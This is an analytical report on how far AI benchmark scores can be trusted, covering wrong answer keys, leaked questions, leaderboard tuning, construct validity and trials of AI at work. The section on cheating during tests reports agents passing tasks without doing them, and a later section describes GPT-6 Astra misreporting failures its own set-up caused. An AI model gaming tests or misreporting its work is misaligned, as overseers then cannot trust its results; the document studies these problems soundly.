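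The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab forecasts that models will match top human performers across technical tests in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. It based the forecast on a straight line through the three best models at each point in time. The interval looks too narrow. GPT-5 scores 2.81 on the lab's scale, and top performers score 4.53. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found, models would need just over three years from August 2025 to close that gap, and would match top performers in autumn 2028. The human level is also uncertain because it is based on two scores. At the same rate of progress, an error of half a unit in that level would move the date by about 11 months.

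The lab's later version uses separate scales for different skills and projects progress forward from September 2026 at the pace of the previous year and a half. In six of its ten runs, models match experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028. On agentic work, they pass committees of experts by mid-2027. The version gives probabilities of 85% to 95% that models have already passed every human group on science tests. The 95% intervals for the future dates extend several years later, to as late as 2035.

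The other four runs place models below average people on puzzles, and they give later dates for puzzles and earlier dates for agentic tasks. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, which came out after the lab made these forecasts, make that placement less plausible, although the lab's puzzle scale relies mainly on other tests.

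## Flawed questions, leaked questions and gamed scores

A benchmark score can be too low because the answer key is wrong or the grading software rejects correct answers. It can be too high because the model saw the questions in training, the developer tuned the model to a leaderboard, or the model cheated during the test. Forecasts and trend lines use the scores without correcting for these errors.

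### Wrong answer keys

In one GSM8K word problem, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300. The total is $2,180, but the answer key gives $2,280. An MMLU question asks which of four terms is not a classic security property. The key lists availability, which is a classic security property, and the right answer is correctness. Grading software can also mark a correct answer wrong when the key is right. One program rejected "$7.00" because the key listed 7.

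These examples come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025). Rechecking thousands of questions by hand takes too much work, so they used models' results to choose which ones to check. They assume that a model's total score summarizes its ability well. If so, every question fits the capability index's formula with the same slope, so a stronger model is more likely to get any question right. If weak models do better on a question than strong ones, something is probably wrong with it.

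Suppose three strong and three weak models answer two questions:

| | Strong models correct | Weak models correct | Correlation with strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | +0.71 |
| Question with a wrong key | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | −0.71 |

On the second question, the answer key is wrong, so the strong models all lose the mark for giving the true answer, while two weak models gain it by making the same mistake as the key. Truong and colleagues applied a related measure, each question's average correlation with all the others, to nine benchmarks. Reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical tests, then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark.

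The method can't detect a flawed question that every model fails, because the results don't vary between models and so can't be correlated. It can also flag a sound question that needs a different ability from the rest of the test. It works better with many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

People often misquote the results. Stanford HAI gives them as error rates "ranging from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K", but they describe only the 50 flagged questions from each benchmark, not the whole test. They also appear to be counts rather than percentages, because the same chart includes 9, 23 and 31, and a percentage of 50 questions has to be even. As a count, GSM8K's 42 out of 50 is 84%, which matches the highest rate that Truong and colleagues report. Reviewers therefore confirmed flaws in 4% to 84% of the flagged questions, depending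 on the benchmark, and in 147 of 450 (33%) across all nine. Truong told Stanford HAI that more than eight in ten flagged questions had flaws, but that is true only of GSM8K.

For GSM8K as a whole, a better estimate is that about 10% of questions are invalid. An earlier revision had marked 88 of the study's 997 questions as invalid, and Truong and colleagues' reviewer found 16 more. A separate check of the first 100 questions found about 30 invalid, but around 28 of those were grading faults in the software that had produced the scores, which a better grader would avoid.

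Errors on this scale can change the ranking of the leading models. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last to second place on GSM8K after the earlier revision.

### The answers in Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

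One cause was light checking. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. The other cause was the rule that a question had to defeat the leading models. A model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key appears to fail, so nearly all such questions pass the filter. If just 5% of the roughly 70,000 attempted questions had a wrong key and all of those got through, they would make up

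(0.05 × 70,000) / 13,000 ≈ 0.27

or 27% of the 13,000 or so questions that reached the reviewers. Any benchmark that keeps only the questions models fail has this problem.

The exam's makers later checked the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. A revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that experts disagreed with the official answer on 18% of these questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough. The higher figure is close to FutureHouse's, so much of the difference between the two audits may come from how many experts had to object. Neither result necessarily applies to the mathematics questions, whose answers are usually easier to verify.

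Artificial Analysis divides the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, the refined version of HLE, equally between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it without tools in the firm's October 2026 tests. Anthropic reported that the same model scored 67.7% on the original exam with tools. Tools added 5 to 11 points to other models' scores, so the refined set is probably easier for Opus 5.5. One would expect scores to rise if the makers removed questions whose listed answers were wrong, but they may also have removed some hard questions.

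### What a perfect solver would score

Suppose a share e of a test's questions is flawed. If a model answers a share a of the sound questions correctly and matches the key on a share m of the flawed ones, its score is

s = a × (1 − e) + m × e

A perfect solver (a = 1) that never matches a wrong answer key scores 1 − e, or 90% on a test with 10% flawed questions.

The highest possible score on Humanity's Last Exam depends on how many questions are faulty in the subjects nobody has audited. If the only wrong answers were the 29% or so that FutureHouse found in chemistry and biology, about 93 of the 2,500 questions would be faulty and a perfect solver would score 96%. If 18% of the whole exam were faulty, a perfect solver would score 82%, which is below the 90% often quoted for human experts. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% would then amount to about 90% of the sound questions.

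FrontierMath shows how long errors can go unnoticed in a private test. In May 2026, when the test was 18 months old, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of all problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The errors made models look worse at mathematics than they were. If a third of the original answers were wrong, a perfect solver would have scored about 67%, and the best score at the end of 2025, 40.7%, would have been equivalent to 61% on sound problems.

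### Leaked questions

The simplest test for contamination is to ask a model to recite a question or its answer. A model that can do this has almost certainly seen the material. Failing the test proves little, because training on a question can help a model answer it even if the model can't repeat it word for word.

Testers can also write a new set of questions in the same style and compare the scores. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes researchers who did this for GSM8K, and names Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct among the models with signs of a leak. If a model recalls the answers to a share r of the old questions and solves the rest as well as it solves new ones, then

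r = (old score − new score) / (1 − new score)

A model that scored 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones would have recalled half of the old answers. Recalling that many adds only ten points because the model could have solved most of those questions anyway. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are equally hard, which testers can check by giving both sets to people.

Yearly exams such as the AIME allow this comparison with new questions, but they are short, so one question out of 15 is worth almost 7 percentage points. New questions can also resemble old ones.

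OpenAI could see some of the problems in FrontierMath's top tier. GPT-5 Pro solved 11% of those problems and 25% of the hidden ones. With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that leaks produced the score.

Many testers now keep their questions private. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current index are private, and they carry 60% of the weight. Privacy reduces leaks but doesn't rule them out, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

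### Why SWE-bench Verified lost favour

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, had faulty tests and leaked answers. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create.

OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

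| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail the description doesn't mention, such as a particular function name | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't ask for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

The audit found 82 faulty tasks. Even if the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound, that would be 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. OpenAI called the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve, so a perfect programmer without inside information would score about 84%.

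SWE-bench's tasks leaked because they came from public software projects, whose code and release notes are common training material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. In one case, Gemini reproduced a task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

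OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leak added, but it reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The model's reasoning for one task included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description omitted, and the software version that introduced it. If leaked knowledge explained all 31 solutions, it would have added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score.

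Later scores are even harder to explain by skill alone. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026, which corresponds to about 478 solved tasks. OpenAI found no faults in 418 of the tasks, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 60 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the required details from each project's conventions, or the engineers may have been too quick to call some tasks impossible. If the engineers were right, at least 12 points of the score come from tasks that a good programmer would be expected to fail.

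OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its probe found some leaks there too, but they were rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Tuning models to a leaderboard

On the Arena website, users write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes produce a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating. On the usual chess scale, the chance that users prefer a model with a lead of d points is

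1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena allowed a few companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes instead of 50%. In March 2026 the best models from the top four companies were 22 points apart, according to Stanford HAI, which would give the leader 53% of the votes against the fourth.

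The researchers also submitted several versions of their own models and found that this raised the best score even when the versions were identical, in which case the whole gain is luck. When the versions differ, choosing the best one also selects for the style that voters like. Data from the site can help a developer train a model towards that style, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

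The issue drew wider attention in 2025, when critics accused Meta of using specialised versions of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard rankings, and of possibly training on benchmark test questions. Meta disputed the claims, and Stanford HAI reports the dispute without saying who was right. The first accusation is easier to check, because outsiders can compare the leaderboard model with the public one. Settling the second would require access to the training data or a comparison with newly written questions.

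### Cheating during tests

An AI agent, which uses tools and works in many steps, can sometimes pass a task without doing it as intended. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. The rates below are the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

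| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These two companies also hold most of the recent records in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

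A cheated run can add at most one false success, so a model that cheats in 4% of runs on a test can have gained no more than 4 points. Gray Swan's rates don't transfer directly to other tests, which may offer more or fewer chances to cheat. To find the rate on a given test, testers have to review the records of its runs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a language model do this and treats the result as a minimum, because the model misses some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, also has people review each case its software finds, and gives the same warning about missed cases. Testers can mark the cases they find as failures, as Anthropic did on Humanity's Last Exam.

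### How much of the rise these faults explain

Errors in answer keys can't explain much of the rise in scores since 2021, because they mostly lower the scores of strong models. They would raise scores only if models had learned the wrong answers from leaked keys.

Leaks are a more plausible cause of the later gains, but they were possible from the start. MMLU's questions came from free websites, so even GPT-3's training data could have included some of them. Leaks can explain later gains only to the extent that leakage increased. It probably did, as developers trained on more text and people discussed the benchmarks online.

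The best evidence comes from tests whose answers could not have leaked, or were unlikely to have leaked. Models gained as much on the mathematical olympiad's new problems, FrontierMath's unpublished top tier and the UK AI Security Institute's private biology questions as they did on public tests. Bots also caught up with professional forecasters at predicting events that had not yet happened.

Cheating can't have affected the MMLU and GPQA results much, since a model that answers from memory, without tools, has little opportunity to cheat. It could matter more for agents' scores on long programming tasks. None of the test records described so far are based on Arena ratings.

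Developers may also have trained models on large numbers of problems resembling the tests, which is harder to rule out. This would raise scores on fresh and private versions too, so none of the checks above would detect it. The models would still be better at answering new test questions, but they might not be better at other kinds of work.

For most tests, leaks and cheating probably account for a few points of a rise of 50 or more. They matter far more when comparing leading models. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose by 14.6 points between the end of 2025 and June 2026, and faulty tasks could account for up to 12 of those points.

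## From a test score to a claim about ability

Even a score free of leaks, cheating and faulty answer keys only describes how a model did on one set of questions. Most people want to know something broader, such as whether a model that outscores biologists on a biology test is better than they are at biology. That conclusion follows only if five premises are true:

1. The score is sound.
2. The human figure is fair.
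3. The test samples the ability that the work requires.
4. High average accuracy means dependable work.
5. Results on isolated tasks carry over to real settings.

Most of the AI scores described so far are accurate to within a few points. The human figures range from several measured scores for GPQA to a 90% figure for Humanity's Last Exam that cannot be traced to a source. The other three premises need evidence from outside the test.

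### What a test samples

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which no one can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. If a benchmark for intelligence has high construct validity, a model that scores well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if validity is low, the score may be irrelevant or misleading.

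A person's exam score can predict skills that the exam doesn't test, because people usually pick up those skills while learning enough to pass. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam has almost always spent years at medical school, examining patients and watching illnesses develop. That experience usually teaches them to notice when a patient is too frightened to mention a symptom, which written questions can't test. A language model learns from text and from problems with checkable answers, so the same score is weaker evidence that it has such skills. It may have them, but evaluators have to test for them separately.

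A test can also miss skills within its own subject. The AIME mathematics exam bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score on the exam would not predict accuracy with larger numbers, where language models struggle. A student who can solve AIME problems can also do long multiplication, so the examiners had no reason to test it.

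To find out how often benchmark builders deal with such problems, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine specialists then reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
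| Takes questions from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Includes a human baseline for comparison | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed. The review is a better guide to research habits than to the famous tests, because it gives obscure and well-known benchmarks equal weight and leaves out tests that companies published on their own. The reviewers also had to make judgement calls. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

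A benchmark can have a weakness and still be useful. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although leaked questions have probably raised its scores. They are less comfortable with using it as a test of general logical reasoning.

A different way to study construct validity is to look for patterns in the scores. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in much the same order, and a test of reasoning should agree less well with a test of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which they kept 48 after removing those with saturated or unreliable results. They measured agreement by rank correlation:

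ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. If two tests rank five models identically except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other. Desai and colleagues then predicted individual answers, assuming either that two tests measured one shared ability or that each measured its own. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by an average of 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The reasoning tests therefore had slightly less in common with each other than with the knowledge tests.

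This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model, because the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to be better at everything. Children aged 5 to 15 would similarly rank in much the same order on reading and arithmetic, because age improves both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model is strong overall but poor evidence about its reasoning in particular.

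The way a test is scored can matter more than its subject. In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Format and subject are hard to separate completely, because many of the refusal tests also share a format, with free answers graded by another model.

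Some tests appear to measure the wrong thing. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

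### Accuracy over many steps

Suppose that a job has 20 steps, that a model gets each step right 97% of the time, and that any mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of success is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or 54%. Over 100 steps it falls to 5%. Raising the accuracy of each step from 97% to 99.5% would raise success over 20 steps to 90%, although on many benchmarks a difference of 2.5 points would be within the sampling error.

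Mistakes are not independent in practice. On Humanity's First Exam, Google's test of elementary tasks, the best models' errors clustered in particular questions. If the same is true at work, a model will do better than 54% on jobs that avoid its weak spots and fail repeatedly on jobs that don't. An employer could accept that if the weak spots were known in advance, but average accuracy doesn't reveal them.

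The assumption that nobody corrects the mistakes is also too pessimistic. If a model notices and repairs a share c of its own errors, the chance of getting through a step safely becomes

1 − 0.03 × (1 − c)

With c = 0.8, the success rate per step is 99.4%, which gives 89% over 20 steps and 55% over 100. Catching four errors in five lets the model take about five times as many steps at the same reliability.

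Models seem to be getting better at avoiding or fixing mistakes in long tasks. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that some models still recommended walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned, but it suspected that a model would catch such a slip in a larger task, even if not on the first pass. That was an opinion, and the growth of METR's time horizons is better evidence. A 40-hour task can be treated as 160 stretches of 15 minutes, each with the same chance of a fatal error that the model never fixes. A model that completes half of such tasks must get through each stretch 99.6% of the time, because 0.996¹⁶⁰ is roughly a half. By the same calculation, GPT-4, with its horizon of 3.5 minutes, would get through a 15-minute stretch about 5% of the time.

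The calculation can't show whether newer models make fewer mistakes or repair more of them. METR's tasks are also mostly programming, where a model can run its code and see that something is broken. Other kinds of work have no such check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing in the results forced GPT-6 Astra to notice that its own set-up had caused the failures.

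Unreliable work can still save time if a person can check it quickly. Suppose that someone needs time T to do a job and time c to check the model's attempt, and does the job from scratch whenever the attempt has failed. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average time is

c + (1 − p) × T

which is less than T only when p is greater than c/T. At a 54% success rate, a one-hour job that takes 15 minutes to check would take 43 minutes on average. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average is 73 minutes, and the person would do better to work alone. The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure, so it flatters the model.

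### Programmers using AI

In a randomised trial in 2025, METR tested whether AI saved experienced programmers time. The 16 participants were long-standing contributors to large open-source projects. They supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

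The programmers in the trial usually used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour did not mean it would help them with tasks of an hour or two, because METR bases its horizons on the times of people who are new to the code, and these programmers knew their projects well. They could do the work quickly themselves, while reading and correcting a model's code still took time, so c/T was high. The result is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, but it does show that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

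METR repeated the experiment with newer models and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models probably speed programmers up meaningfully, because the raw data likely understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

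Such choices can hide a large effect. Imagine a programmer with ten equally long tasks. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference on the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer withholds the five tasks where AI helps, the trial will show no saving.

METR now considers this design unreliable, partly because many programmers run several AI agents at once. A programmer who waits an hour for one agent may finish three other tasks in that time, so the time spent on each task no longer measures productivity. The evidence supports the claim that AI has gone from slowing experienced programmers down to speeding them up, but not a precise figure for the gain.

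METR also studied the quality of the code. A fix that passes SWE-bench's tests is useful only if the project's maintainers are willing to add it. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes written by AI, and they would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted. After adjusting for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 points lower than the automatic score.

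The review covered models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism. A human contributor whose fix has the wrong style or breaks another part of the program normally gets comments and tries again. The gap therefore applies to first attempts and would probably shrink if the models could do the same.

### The public using medical chatbots

A medical exam question contains the facts a doctor needs, but a patient may not know which facts matter. University of Oxford researchers studied this difference in a randomised trial, reported in the 2025 paper *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some participants used one of three language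 models, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important details when describing the problem and did not always act on a correct suggestion. The models' scores on standard medical questions did not predict these results.

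The trial used chatbots from 2024, including GPT-4o. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, so the size of the gap in the trial can't be used to estimate the gap in late 2026. But the reason for the gap remains, since a test that supplies all the relevant facts can't measure how well a model obtains them. Doctors had a similar difficulty in the diagnosis study by Goh and colleagues. They gained little from using GPT-4, even though it scored well on its own.

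Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this problem affects AI testing as a whole, because most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone. A model's score when working alone doesn't predict how well people will work with it. The paper cites research in which a more accurate AI made the human-AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. The effect also depends on how people use a model. In one study of creative work, non-experts came closer to expert quality when they asked a model for feedback on their own drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote the draft, because its version anchored their thinking. In another study, people and AI appraised medical evidence better together than either did alone.

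### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Some claims that AI is better than experts are about replacing people rather than helping them. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find some of the context themselves, whereas GDPval's requests had supplied all of it. Epoch AI graded the results against a list of what it expects from its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

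Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Given many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 designed a chart with too much information, while a human designer made a simple, clear one. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

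In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

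The 17-point difference is a reason not to read an index score as a measure of usefulness at work. But this is a small test by one employer, whose staff set the standard and judged the work. The 100% is also a requirement rather than a measured human score. Employees' first drafts need revision too, and nobody knows what those drafts would score on average against the same list.

The test also leaves out tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies only to work that Epoch AI had not already handed over to models.

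### Scores that are too low

The evidence so far mostly concerns scores that overstate models' abilities, but scores can also understate them. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used structured answer formats, such as a particular kind of data file. A model can give the right answer and still lose the mark because of a formatting mistake. A single attempt can also miss an ability. In one set of experiments that Bean and colleagues describe, the best results came from responses the model rarely produced, so it could do the tasks even though it usually failed them. Small token limits, refusals and wrong answer keys also lower scores.

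Results outside any test are harder for a sceptic to explain away. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said the model had already helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. Proving an open conjecture is part of mathematicians' work, rather than a sample from which one has to infer how well a model would do that work, so the third and fifth premises hold almost automatically. Dependability also matters less, because a proof checker can reject a hundred failed proofs and keep one that succeeds. The inference from scores to ability is therefore strongest for proving theorems. Mathematicians also choose which problems are worth solving and develop new theories, and a solved problem is weaker evidence of the ability to do those things.

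Some experienced users make a broader claim. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether the model is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer, and answers "almost". Mollick thinks the areas where it is still much worse than people are harder to describe, because the problems are no longer simple errors or invented facts. This is one user's judgement, and the definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks. But Mollick tried the model on open-ended requests rather than exam questions, so the judgement doesn't depend on benchmarks.

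### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs and programs with test suites, and open-ended tasks, which include most research, design and advice. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

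Reviewers reject most human submissions to the leading AI conferences too, so a few rejections would not by themselves show that the agents are worse than human researchers. But METR found the same division between long programming tasks and tasks that call for judgement, and Epoch AI found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that requires judgement or picking up a style from examples. This division also fits how developers train reasoning models, which works best when a program can check the answers.

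Whether the gap is growing is less certain, because models have also improved at open-ended work. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge whole freelance projects, the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This 13.3-point gain is close to the 14.6-point rise in the best SWE-bench Verified score between the end of 2025 and June 2026. The odds of success rose about sevenfold on the freelance projects and fivefold on the software repairs.

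Neither measure shows the gap between these two tests widening. The comparison is rough because better scaffolds contributed to the freelance result and scores on SWE-bench Verified were close to the maximum. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models and scaffolds, which would give a more direct answer.
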